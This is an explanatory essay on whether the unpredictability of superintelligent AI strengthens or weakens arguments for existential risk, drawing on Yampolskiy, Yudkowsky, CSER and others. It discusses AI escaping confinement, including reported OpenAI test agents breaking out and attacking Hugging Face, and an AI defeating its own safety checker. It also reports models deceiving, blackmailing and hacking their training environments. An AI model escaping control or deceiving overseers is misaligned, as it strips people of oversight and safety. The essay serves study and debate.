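# Does the unpredictability of advanced AI support or undermine the case for existential risk?

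## What it means to call an AI unpredictable

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Anyone who argues that the risk is serious is making a bold forecast. Many of the people who make it also hold that nobody can forecast what an AI far more intelligent than humans would do, and the two claims seem to be in tension. If nobody can predict how a powerful system will behave, that seems a good reason to fear it and an equally good reason to doubt anyone who claims to know that it will kill us.

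Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation, make a stark forecast in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the book (2025), they think it is easy to predict that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. According to a review in Lawfare, an outlet on law and security, this thesis remains unproven and depends on three questions: how hard it is to align an AI (to give it goals that people would endorse), whether a misaligned AI could overthrow humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The review expresses doubt that Yudkowsky and Soares can settle any of these conclusively.

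In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses unpredictability to argue against two opposing views. He answers people who think a trained AI cannot turn dangerous with evidence that AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control. He also rejects the view that catastrophe is inevitable, because AI behaviour is too hard to predict from first principles for a tidy theoretical argument to prove it. The two arguments are consistent, since unpredictability counts against confidence in either direction. Amodei calls misalignment a real risk but denies that first principles make it even probable, which leaves open how large the risk is.

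Part of the answer depends on what "risk" means. *Existential Risks*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), defines an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition excludes a Nazi-style empire that lasts a decade, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom also sets a low bar for calling something a risk. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. This turned out to be physically impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because, given what was known at the time, the disaster had some subjective probability. By that standard, a catastrophe is a risk if we cannot rule it out, even if nobody has shown that it is likely.

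The AI in question is usually a superintelligence, meaning one that outperforms the best humans at almost every mental task. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any person intellectually, including at designing better machines. Amodei described a similar "powerful AI" that would be smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields. He thought it might be only one or two years away, or much further.

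### Moves, reasoning, goals and outcome

Someone might want to predict at least four things about a mind: its moves, its reasoning, its goals and the outcome. Its moves are its individual actions or decisions, and its reasoning is the steps by which it arrives at them. Its goals are the kinds of outcome its behaviour tends to bring about across varied circumstances. This definition assumes nothing about desires or an inner life. The outcome is the state of the world its moves lead to.

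Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence* illustrates the difference between these with a car ride through an unfamiliar city. A local friend offers to drive him to the airport. He has no idea which way the friend will go at each junction, but he is confident before he gets into the car that he will arrive at the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived across town and took different turns. His confidence depends on believing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city, and he would lose it if he stopped believing any of the three.

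A taxi ride illustrates the other combinations. A passenger can know that the driver is trying to reach the airport and still be wrong about where the car will end up, because a driver who is new to the city may get lost. If the driver reads out her next twelve turns, a passenger without a map knows her moves but not where they lead. If she explains that she always takes the emptier street, the passenger knows her reasoning but can't predict which way she will turn without seeing the traffic ahead. And if the tank is nearly empty and every filling station is shut, the passenger can predict that the car will stop within a few miles without knowing the driver's goal, reasoning or route.

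Some forecasts about AI rely on limits or pressures that, like the empty tank, apply whatever a system's goals are. Pointing out that the goals are unknown does not refute these forecasts, but the forecaster still has to show that the limit or pressure is real.

Writers on AI often use one word for all four things. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to predict, precisely and consistently, which specific actions a system will take, even if we know its final goals. This is a claim about predicting moves precisely, and Yampolskiy says that predictions better than chance remain possible. Someone could accept all of this and still predict the outcome, as the airport passenger does.

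### Where unpredictability comes from

Unpredictability also has different causes, of which randomness is the most familiar. A chatbot usually picks each word, or piece of a word, at random from a weighted set of options, so the same question can get different answers.

A system with no randomness can still be hard to predict, because its mechanism may be opaque even to an observer who has full access to it. Studying the system sometimes helps, but only up to a point. A contributor to Edge's *What Scientific Concept Would Improve Everybody's Cognitive Toolkit?* (2011) argued that predicting an event means knowing a shortcut to it, and that not every event has one. Entirely non-random systems therefore produce surprises. Yampolskiy cites a similar idea, Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility, which holds that the only way to find out what certain complex programs will do is to run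 them. But he also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some of these processes become predictable at a coarser level of description, where they could reproduce the large-scale behaviour without tracking the small-scale details.

A third source is skill greater than the observer's, which makes a mind's moves hard to predict even for someone who knows what it is trying to do. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains that a person who knew exactly where a chess champion would move could play at least as well as the champion by making those moves. The combination of less certainty about the moves and more certainty about the result is called Vingean uncertainty. The principle applies only in domains too complicated for perfect play. In noughts and crosses, a player can survey every possibility, so even a genius cannot surprise anyone.

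The fourth source of unpredictability is circumstances that a system has never encountered. Even a long, spotless record may be little help in predicting how the system will behave in them. Amodei notes that AI models are known to behave differently under different circumstances, so a fault could arise in training and never show up in tests. This source matters especially for existential risk because an AI that could overpower humanity would be in a position no earlier system had occupied, and people could hardly build up a record of such cases by trial and error.

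Of the four, randomness and skill are the easiest to confuse, because they can look identical to an observer. Suppose one taxi driver tosses a coin at every junction and another has lived in the city all his life. A passenger without a map gives even odds to left and right at each turn, for both drivers. Over twenty junctions there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences of turns, and the passenger has no reason to favour any of them in either car. If a hundred of those sequences end at the airport, the coin-tosser gets there about once in ten thousand trips, while the local nearly always does.

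The passenger's odds on each turn are the same in both cars, but the local chooses turns because of what lies beyond them, while the coin falls the same way whatever the city looks like. So if the local unexpectedly turns down an alley, he has probably spotted roadworks, whereas the same turn decided by the coin just leaves the passenger a little more lost.

All this assumes that the local is going to the airport. If he has another destination in mind, he will reach it just as reliably, so his unexpected turns shouldn't reassure anyone. An observer who attributes an AI's surprising actions to skill therefore has to ask what goal the AI is using that skill to pursue, a question that doesn't arise with dice because they have no goals.

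### Systems that nobody wrote line by line

These distinctions matter in practice for modern AI. Traditional programmers write explicit instructions and can, in principle, trace a behaviour to the lines responsible. To make today's leading systems, engineers start with a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers linked by simple arithmetic, and run an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the results on a vast stock of examples and tasks. The engineers choose the examples, the layout of the network and the measure of success, but they do not specify the steps by which the finished network gets from a question to an answer. In the online *Resources for Chapter 2* of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares stress that such systems violate many assumptions people usually make about human inventions, even though they are code running on computers. Amodei likewise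 compares the process to growing something more than to building it, and later in his essay he concludes that the makers have no natural understanding of how their models work. He says researchers have already seen behaviours that include obsessions, laziness, deception, blackmail, and cheating by hacking the software environment. He also reports that AI systems get predictably better at measured skills as developers add computing power and training. A company may thus be able to predict how capable its next model will be much better than it can predict how the model will behave.

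### Wiener and Vinge

People worried about unpredictable machines long before advanced AI existed. In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, gave a lecture in Chicago that *Science* published the following May. The sentence beneath the title, which later writers often quote, is a warning that learning machines may develop unforeseen strategies "at rates that baffle their programmers".

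*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues against the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Wiener's main example was a draughts program that reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to various features of play. After ten to twenty hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it, and its tactics could be quite unforeseen. Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand every element of such a machine's behaviour. But he feared that, because the machine works so much faster than people do, its designers would not have an "effective understanding" of how it reached its conclusions until it was too late to step in.

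Wiener thought the danger came from combining that delay with a badly chosen goal. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner had set the goal himself and could easily have guessed any single move of the machine (make another bottle), but he failed to foresee the outcome. Wiener's gravest example was a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring of the games did not match what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points even though the country did not survive. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it is running had better be sure that "the purpose put into the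 machine is the purpose which we really desire".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made a much more sweeping claim than Wiener, who described machines whose workings people would grasp too slowly. Vinge thought that people could not foresee the world that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce such intelligence within thirty years, and said that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event the Singularity, a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In his view, writers who tried to imagine the future in detail were already running into "an opaque wall across the future".

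Yet Vinge also described some of what might happen in the future he had called opaque. In the same 1993 essay, he argued that attempts to confine a superhuman mind would fail, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its jailers would find a way to talk itself out. He also named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility.

Others soon questioned how unpredictable a future with superintelligence would be. In September 1998, members of an internet mailing list, including Vinge and Yudkowsky, debated whether humans could understand their successors (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Yampolskiy also quotes Bostrom and the physicist Michael Nielsen, who both thought some predictions were possible. Bostrom predicted with reasonable confidence, for example, that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.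 He added that someone who knew its creators' values might be able to predict far more. Nielsen thought it ridiculous to say that no useful predictions were possible, since the laws of physics alone would exclude some futures.

People give three main answers to this puzzle. Some say that unpredictability supports the case for existential risk, because nobody can ensure that humans would survive a superintelligence whose behavior nobody can predict. Others say that it undermines the case, because forecasts of extinction deserve as much distrust as any other forecast about advanced AI. Still others say that unpredictability is overstated, because people who cannot predict a system's next action may still be able to predict a good deal about the eventual outcome.

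## The view that an AI we cannot predict cannot be made safe

Engineers usually show that a system is safe by working out how it might behave and testing those cases. If nobody can work out how a superintelligence might behave, nobody can test it properly, and whoever switches it on risks everyone's life. People who reason this way see unpredictability itself as the main reason to fear advanced AI.

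Roman Yampolskiy, who defines unpredictability in terms of an AI's specific actions, is a prominent defender of this view. In a September 2026 interview on the podcast The Great Simplification, he said that someone who builds a program to book flights can list the mistakes it might make, such as choosing a flight that leaves after the date the passenger has to arrive, and test for each one. He argued that nobody can write such a list for a system that does new physics, because nobody knows what it will invent.

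### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy has also tried to prove by contradiction that people cannot predict a superintelligence. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. She could then make the same decisions herself, which would make her as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

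This is a stricter form of the argument about the chess champion. The contradiction arises only if the person predicts every decision correctly, or at least enough of them to match the superintelligence's results. Someone who predicted ninety-nine decisions in a hundred might still fall well short of those results, because the one they missed could be the brilliant one. So the proof shows that people would fail to foresee some of a superintelligence's decisions, but not which ones, or whether the decision to harm people is among them. Other decisions could still be predictable, just as even a beginner can predict a world champion's next move when only one move is legal.

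The proof also assumes that the person works without help. If she had a second copy of the superintelligence, and its program involved no randomness, she could predict every decision by giving the copy the same inputs. She would not need to be any cleverer than before, although the second copy would pose a risk too.

Yampolskiy grants much of this, since his definition of unpredictability allows predictions better than chance. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that an observer's surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the system. Accordingly, he concluded in 2019 that unpredictability rules out AI that is 100 per cent safe, but that people can still make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they design.

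### From unpredictable to uncontrollable

A year later, Yampolskiy (2020) went much further in *On Controllability of AI*, arguing that people cannot permanently control a superintelligence because no safe design exists.

Unpredictability is one of many pieces of evidence he offers. Others are that people could not fully understand a superintelligence's explanations of its decisions, that nobody can completely verify complex software, and that fields as distant as economics and physics have impossibility results of their own. Each relies on the idea that controlling a system requires solving several smaller problems, and that if even one of these is unsolvable, so is the problem of control. Prediction is one of the smaller problems because an operator who cannot tell what a system is about to do does not know when to step in.

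He also offers a direct argument about control. He imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car to stop, and describes four ways in which the car might respond:

- Under explicit control, it stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place.
- Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
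- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and takes the passenger to the gym because exercise would do him good.

He argues that explicit control fails because of a paradox. If someone orders the car to "Disobey!", it breaks the order whether it obeys or disobeys. Delegated control fails because the AI is in charge, however kindly it behaves. The two options in between trade some safety for some control and guarantee neither.

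The paradox is sound but proves very little. It shows that no machine can carry out every order a person could put into words, which no human employee can do either. A passenger would have no reason to complain about a car that obeyed every order except "Disobey!" Like the proof about prediction, this argument rules out only perfection. To conclude that catastrophe follows, Yampolskiy must also assume that imperfect control of a superintelligence is as bad as none. He says outright that there is "no such thing as partial safety" where existential impacts are concerned.

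Yampolskiy's reason is that a superintelligence would have to stay safe for ever. In the interview he compared people who hope to control one to inventors of perpetual motion machines, because they want a "perpetual safety machine" that never makes a mistake, however much it improves itself and whoever tries to hack it. The podcast's host, Nate Hagens, said that Yampolskiy has put the odds of AI eventually causing human extinction above 99 per cent. That estimate has no time limit, and even a small constant risk becomes a near certainty over a long enough period. If the chance of a fatal mistake were 1 per cent every year, humanity would have about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries.

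But the calculation requires the risk to stay roughly constant, or at least not to shrink too fast. If it started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total risk over all future time would be less than 2 per cent. Yampolskiy expects the risk to grow, because he thinks that control weakens as capability increases. This forecast about how AI and safety methods will develop may be right, but neither of his proofs supports it. The calculation also counts only fatal mistakes. Harmless software mistakes are common, so the fact that every complex system eventually fails is little evidence of how often one would fail in a way that kills everybody.

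### The halting problem

Other researchers have based a similar conclusion on one of the best-established results in computer science, which concerns the halting problem, the problem of telling whether a program will ever finish. The answer is obvious for a program that adds two numbers and prints the total, or for one that prints "hello" forever, but many programs are hard to classify. One example is a program that goes through the even numbers above 2 and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. A conjecture from 1742 holds that there is no such number, and for centuries mathematicians could neither prove nor refute it. Anyone who could tell whether this program halts would know whether the conjecture is true.

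In 1936 Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently that no general procedure can solve the halting problem for every program. Suppose a checker could take any program and correctly report whether it will halt. Someone could then write a second program, a spoiler, that runs the checker on the spoiler's own code. The spoiler runs for ever if the checker reports that it will halt, and halts if the checker reports that it will run for ever. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

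In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result from halting to almost anything else a program might do. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a particular behavioural feature, such as accepting exactly one password, and others lack it, then no procedure can correctly tell for every program whether it has that feature.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that no checker can take any program and its input and always report correctly whether running it will harm humans. Such a checker would let people block every harmful program and run the rest, but it would also solve the halting problem for every program, which is impossible. For any program that might not halt, someone could write a new program that first runs the original in isolation, where it cannot hurt anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program reaches the harmful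 step only if the original halts, so a report on whether the new program is harmful would also reveal whether the original halts.

To extend this argument from programs in general to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, and that its input could be as complicated as the state of the world. Checking it would then require being able to check every program it might run. Engineers already verify restricted kinds of software, for example in train scheduling. The researchers thought this approach was useless for superintelligence, because a system restricted in that way could not help with problems like epidemics, poverty and climate change.

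### Any program and this program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies threats to humanity's survival, replied within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but denies that it makes safe AI impossible. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but engineers want to know whether a particular program is safe. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, for example, is entirely predictable. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem.

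Every checker gets some program wrong, but that doesn't mean there is one program that every checker gets wrong. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this with calculators. No general method can tell whether any given program will behave like a calculator, because a program could be written to do arithmetic correctly only if some other program halts. Manufacturers still make reliable calculators because they have no reason to build one like that.

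The busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues discuss in their paper, also shows that people can solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution. A busy beaver is a very simple machine that starts with a blank tape and writes as many marks as any machine of its size can before it halts. No general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2021 the best known machine with five internal states wrote 4,098 marks in 47,176,870 steps, but nobody had managed to prove that about forty others would never halt. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled all the remaining cases and confirmed the record. That result took decades of work on machines far simpler than any AI, so it should not reassure anyone who has to check a large system by next year.

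The theorem also sets no time limit. In an online discussion, a specialist in programming languages explained this with a real mouse called Crumbs. Can anyone predict whether Crumbs will walk into a humane trap? If we think of the mouse's brain as running a program, Rice's theorem might seem to forbid it. But the programs that defeat a checker are peculiar ones that run the checker and do the reverse, and Crumbs is in no position to do that. Besides, people want to know whether Crumbs will walk into the trap today, not whether it would happen at some point in an endless life. A question with a deadline always has a method of solution in principle, since a checker can run the program for a fixed number of steps and see what happens. (Crumbs did walk into the trap.)

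This refutes the idea that a theorem forbids people from predicting an AI, but it gives them much less help in making the predictions. Running a program is a poor way to find out whether it is dangerous if the run itself could do the damage. Yampolskiy said in the interview that developers used to test a system and then decide whether to release it, but that a capable enough system could escape during the test. Developers who ran it inside a simulation would also have to simulate the world it acts on. And an AI, unlike a mouse, might be able to get hold of its checker and do the opposite of whatever the checker predicts, if it had a reason to.

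Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions exist, so that in the best case people could judge whether a machine is harmful with an error rate that is as small as they like but never zero. They also point out that nobody can prove that opening a smartphone app won't set off a chain of events leading to nuclear war, and that people sensibly go on using their phones. But they doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

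CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. A person with a pencil and enough paper could in principle carry out any program too, but people have reasons for what they choose to work out. Engineers could likewise build an AI that runs only the programs that help with its task. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that language models can also, in principle, carry out any computation, and they put the burden on engineers to show that anyone can build a highly intelligent system without this ability. But an ordinary laptop has the same ability, so it can hardly be what makes an AI dangerous.

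Yampolskiy agrees that developers could, in theory, design an AI that they can check, but he doesn't expect them to. He observed that a safety workshop at a leading machine learning conference with 10,000 attendees might draw 100 of them. Even if those researchers were ten times as productive as everyone else, there would be only about a 9 per cent chance that the first general AI came from them. That leaves a 91 per cent chance of an AI that nobody designed with safety in mind from the start, and he treats such an AI as an arbitrary program.

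The calculation rests on the false assumption that everyone who skips the safety workshop is in effect picking programs at random. Companies want products that do what their customers ask, and calculators became reliable without a calculator safety movement. Yampolskiy would have a stronger argument if he pointed out that developers train today's AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so nobody designed the resulting programs to be checked. These programs aren't arbitrary either, because training selects for good results, but they are much less like a calculator than CSER's examples are.

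### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the argument from the halting problem fails because it applies too broadly. They want an argument specific to intelligent systems that would not apply equally to calculators.

They start from what they call the prediction problem, which is how to tell in advance whether running an AI system will lead to acceptable outcomes. An acceptable outcome might be that humanity survives, that everyone lives in a perpetual utopia, or only that the system never lies to its operators. In each case, they say, someone has to predict whether the system's behaviour will bring about that outcome, but doesn't have to predict every move it will make. They therefore consider prediction more fundamental than alignment, since nobody can know that an AI is aligned without knowing what it will tend to do. They also reject the reply that knowing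 the AI's goals is enough. Whether it is enough matters most to people who think the outcome is predictable.

Their argument turns on deliberation, by which they mean making up one's mind by weighing reasons. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were a safety predictor for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of any deliberation that affects whether it behaves safely.
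3. So there can be no such predictor.

The first premise rests on the idea that deliberation has no shortcut. A woman deciding between pasta and ratatouille has to weigh them up to find out what she will choose. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that a scientist with a detailed enough scan of her brain might predict the choice, but the calculation would take far more work than her decision, so it would not be a shortcut. They admit that they cannot derive the premise from anything more basic. They also admit that it might hold only for human minds, though they think this unlikely because nothing about weighing reasons seems peculiar to humans.

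The premise is plausible for the whole result of a deliberation but much less so for particular features of it. Anyone can be certain that the sum of a thousand even numbers will be even before adding them up. A chess program whose rules allow only legal moves will choose a legal move, however long it deliberates. Predicting safety requires knowing only one feature of the result, whether it is acceptable. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would presumably reply that a highly intelligent system's reasons for and against harming people could be complicated, so predicting harmlessness is nothing like predicting that a sum will be even. They are probably right about a neural network trained on a mass of text. But that depends on how people build the system and doesn't follow from the nature of deliberation.

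The second premise rests on the claims that a safety predictor has to be simpler than the system it applies to, and that a sufficiently intelligent system can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself. Together these imply that the system could use its own predictor. Someone could object to the first claim that a predictor might need more computing power than the AI without being intelligent. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that nobody knows how to build such a predictor. If the predictor were intelligent, people would need another predictor to check it, and so on without end.

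Developers could also keep the predictor away from the AI, or hide the AI's own code from it. The authors call this ad hoc, because they see no way to build a flexible learner that is incapable of learning one particular thing. But developers may not need to do this, because the contradiction arises only in situations where the AI has access to the predictor. They could use the predictor before they switch the system on, to find out how it would behave in other situations. So the argument may show only that no predictor works everywhere, which would still allow one that works in most of the situations that matter. However, a superintelligence might get into the remaining situations on purpose.

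### Predicting with less than certainty

The argument depends on requiring certainty, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recognise. They consider what happens if people settle for a high probability of safety instead. The first premise would then have to be that no intelligent system can predict its own deliberation with high probability, and they agree that this is false. For example, one of them can be fairly confident of not having ice cream for dinner without thinking it over. They conclude that provably safe AI seems impossible, but that their argument doesn't apply to predictions that are only probable.

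They still doubt that such predictions would be good enough. With humanity's survival at stake, they want any probabilistic method to have a proven margin of error, and they know of no method that offers one for systems likely to be generally intelligent. They also appeal to Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, which they take to mean that anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must share that system's structure. A controller for a superintelligence would then be as complex as the superintelligence, and might need just as much checking.

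This reading is too strong. In the wording Yampolskiy quotes, the theorem covers regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible, and people can often manage with less. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without a model of the air currents. It acts only once the temperature has drifted, and Ashby showed that a regulator that relies on such errors can never be perfectly efficient. Thermostats still work well because a room that is briefly half a degree too cold does no harm. However, a controller that learns from errors is of little use if the first serious error is fatal, and Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could fairly say that they have this case in mind.

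If nobody can solve the prediction problem, they say, safety researchers should turn from making artificial general intelligence safe to preventing anyone from building it. Researchers would have to work out which AI research is dangerous, and governments would have to suppress it. They are encouraged that political will has greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and by a project that screens orders for synthetic DNA, which they think companies that rent out computing power could imitate. But they find none of the options appealing. If a personal computer in 2035 is as powerful as a supercomputer was when they wrote, enforcement might require legal limits on home computers, controls inside the hardware or mass surveillance. They still don't want anyone to abandon safety research, because their argument depends on intuitions that may be mistaken.

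In the Great Simplification interview, Yampolskiy called for a permanent ban on general superintelligence and said that a pause would not be enough. He would keep narrow systems, even superhuman ones, for jobs such as curing particular diseases, because people can list the ways a narrow system might fail and test for them.

### Unverified and dangerous

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote their essay for a contest that asked entrants how likely an AI catastrophe is, and they declined to give a probability. They argued that no one can know how systems more intelligent than people will behave. But they also said that their argument is a reason to think catastrophe more likely, because if the prediction problem can't be solved, current work on alignment does little to reduce the danger. These positions are compatible, since a passenger who learns that the brakes don't work can conclude that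 a crash has become more likely without knowing how likely it is. The conclusion does assume, however, that there is a danger for alignment work to reduce.

The same assumption is easy to miss in the word "unsafe". Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a system safe only if people know before they deploy it that it poses no threat. A superintelligence that turned out to be harmless would still have been unsafe in their sense if nobody had known this beforehand. This definition is reasonable, and it fits Bostrom's low bar for calling something an existential risk. Drug regulators apply a similar standard when they keep an untested medicine off the market. They don't have to predict that it will kill anyone, and nobody could infer from their decision that it probably would.

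Anyone who thinks builders must prove their systems safe can argue for a ban solely on the grounds that AI is unpredictable and the stakes are high, but forecasting extinction requires knowing more. Yampolskiy clearly thinks he knows more. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their confinement and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He told his interviewer that this confirmed a prediction he published in 2012, that AI would escape from any confinement. If so, he foresaw an outcome without foreseeing the steps that led to it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable systems are simply unknowable.

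Yampolskiy himself wrote in 2020, however, that losing control to an AI does not necessarily mean existential risk, only that people are no longer in charge. He gave the example of babies, who have no real control over their far more intelligent parents but are much better off with them than without them. Babies cannot predict their parents either, but they are safe with them because their parents care about them. To show that a superintelligence would be dangerous, and not merely unverified, we need a reason to think that it would not care about people or would gain something by harming them. Smartphone apps are also unverified, but nobody has any reason to expect them to start a war.

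## The view that its moves are unpredictable but the outcome is not

Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Yampolskiy that nobody can foresee exactly what a superintelligence will do. But they think that as an AI gets smarter, people can be more confident about where its actions will lead, because a smarter AI is better at achieving its goals. They make this argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, under the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* Their example is Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Someone playing Stockfish 17 can't predict its moves but can easily predict who will win.

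### What it means to call someone a better player

Yudkowsky worked out this argument in two essays in October 2008. In *Belief in Intelligence* he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, is a better player than an ordinary grandmaster he calls Mr. G. Yudkowsky plays about two games a year and can't tell their levels of skill apart. If asked what Kasparov would do in a given position, he could only suggest the best move he can find, and he would give the same answer for Mr. G. So his belief doesn't change which moves he expects, but it does lead him to expect that a game between the two will end in one of the vast number of positions that count as a win for Kasparov. This forecast is vague, but a draw or a loss for Kasparov would count against it.

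The other essay, *Expected Creative Surprises*, describes an opponent that plays random but mostly reasonable-looking moves. Suppose that for every position Yudkowsky writes down how likely he thinks Kasparov is to make each legal move, and a computer then picks moves at random using those odds. On every turn, Yudkowsky would assign the same probabilities to the computer's next move as to Kasparov's. Yet he would lose badly to Kasparov and easily beat the computer. He always makes the best move he can see, whereas the computer sometimes picks one he thinks is poor.

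Yudkowsky's odds could be well calibrated without distinguishing the two opponents. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 10 per cent likely happen a tenth of the time. This takes no knowledge of chess, because someone who gives each of 37 legal moves a 1 in 37 chance is perfectly calibrated. But playing well also requires knowing which positions a move works in. Suppose Yudkowsky gives a 5 per cent chance to a queen sacrifice that looks terrible to him. The computer will play it at random in one such position out of twenty, and will usually lose its queen for nothing. Kasparov might also play it one time in twenty, but he will pick the positions where it wins.

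A surprising move therefore means different things from the two opponents. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, to explain why an unlikely move by a strong player is bad news for its opponent. Deep Blue picks the move it estimates is most likely to win. If it makes a move that seemed unlikely, it must have rated that move above all the others, including the one the observer would have chosen.

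It is odd for Yudkowsky to give the same odds for Kasparov's moves as for the computer's but expect a different result, because the rules of chess determine who has won after any sequence of moves. With unlimited computing power, he could use his odds on each move to work out the probability of every possible game, then add up the probabilities of the games he wins. He would get the same answer for both opponents and realise that his odds for Kasparov's moves were wrong. In practice there are far too many possible games to do this, so he has to base his forecast of the result on something else, such as Kasparov's record of beating strong players.

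No superintelligence has a track record yet. Yudkowsky and Soares can still say that an AI much better than people at steering events will probably get its way, but they can't use its unpredictability to show that it is better. In Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky points out that an AI less competent than people overall may still surprise them, because it searches among options that humans find hard to think about. He thinks this could explain most anecdotes about AI programs doing surprising things.

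### How sure a chess player can be

Chess players can put a number on their chances by using Elo ratings, which measure how strong a player is. If the opponent's rating is higher by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A win is worth one point and a draw half a point, so equally rated players each expect half the points. Every extra 400 points of rating difference multiplies the stronger player's odds by ten.

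A world champion rated 2882, about as high as any human has reached, would be 718 points below an engine rated 3600. The champion's expected score against the engine would be 1 / (1 + 10^1.795), or about 1.6 per cent. In a hundred games, that would be roughly three draws and ninety-seven defeats.

A rating of 3600 is realistic for a top engine. In February, Schüle (2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 3612 on a single processor in *CEGT*, a set of computer chess rating lists. But an engine's rating depends a great deal on the list. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, reported 4093 for Stockfish 18 at Fischer random chess and 3829 at Chess324, two variants that shuffle the pieces at the start. The same group of testers produced both ratings, which differ by 264 points.

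Human and engine ratings are even harder to compare. The chess website Lichess explains that ratings only compare players within the same pool. Adding 500 points to every rating in a pool would not change the formula's predictions about games within it. Champions earn their ratings by playing other people and engines earn theirs by playing other engines, so subtracting 2882 from 3600 is a bit like subtracting a temperature in Celsius from one in Fahrenheit.

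Some enthusiasts have tried to convert between the two scales. In the forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, Kai Laskos suggested as a rule of thumb that the scales meet at 2800 and that each CCRL point is worth about 0.70 points on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. If the rule holds for the engine in the example, its rating of 3600 becomes 3360, the gap shrinks to 478 points, and the champion's expected score rises to about 6 per cent.

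That is nearly four times the original figure, and it may also be wrong. The thread dates from the time of Stockfish 7, and one of its contributors dismissed another conversion formula as useless outside the range of its data. Today's engines are probably outside the range of any data on games against people. But the champion loses the match badly on either figure, so a fourfold error in the odds doesn't change the prediction of who will win.

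### Pinball

Chess suits a clever player unusually well because both players can see the whole board, the rules never change, and only the players move the pieces. Outside games, even a perfect reasoner has to act on incomplete information, and in some situations a tiny gap in that information makes its forecast badly wrong.

A system is chaotic if small differences in how it starts grow exponentially. The weather is the usual example. AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, has investigated whether chaos limits what a superintelligence could do. As part of that work, *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) calculates how quickly any player, however intelligent, would become unable to predict the ball's path.

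He simplified the table to three round discs arranged in a triangle, with no slope and no friction. The player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them for as long as possible. Suppose each disc has radius R and the gap between any two is at least L. Now imagine two balls that approach a disc on parallel paths, a tiny distance db apart:

- Because the disc is curved, the balls hit it at slightly different angles. A ball travelling a distance b to one side of the disc's centre hits it at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. So the two angles differ by dθ = db / (R cos θ).
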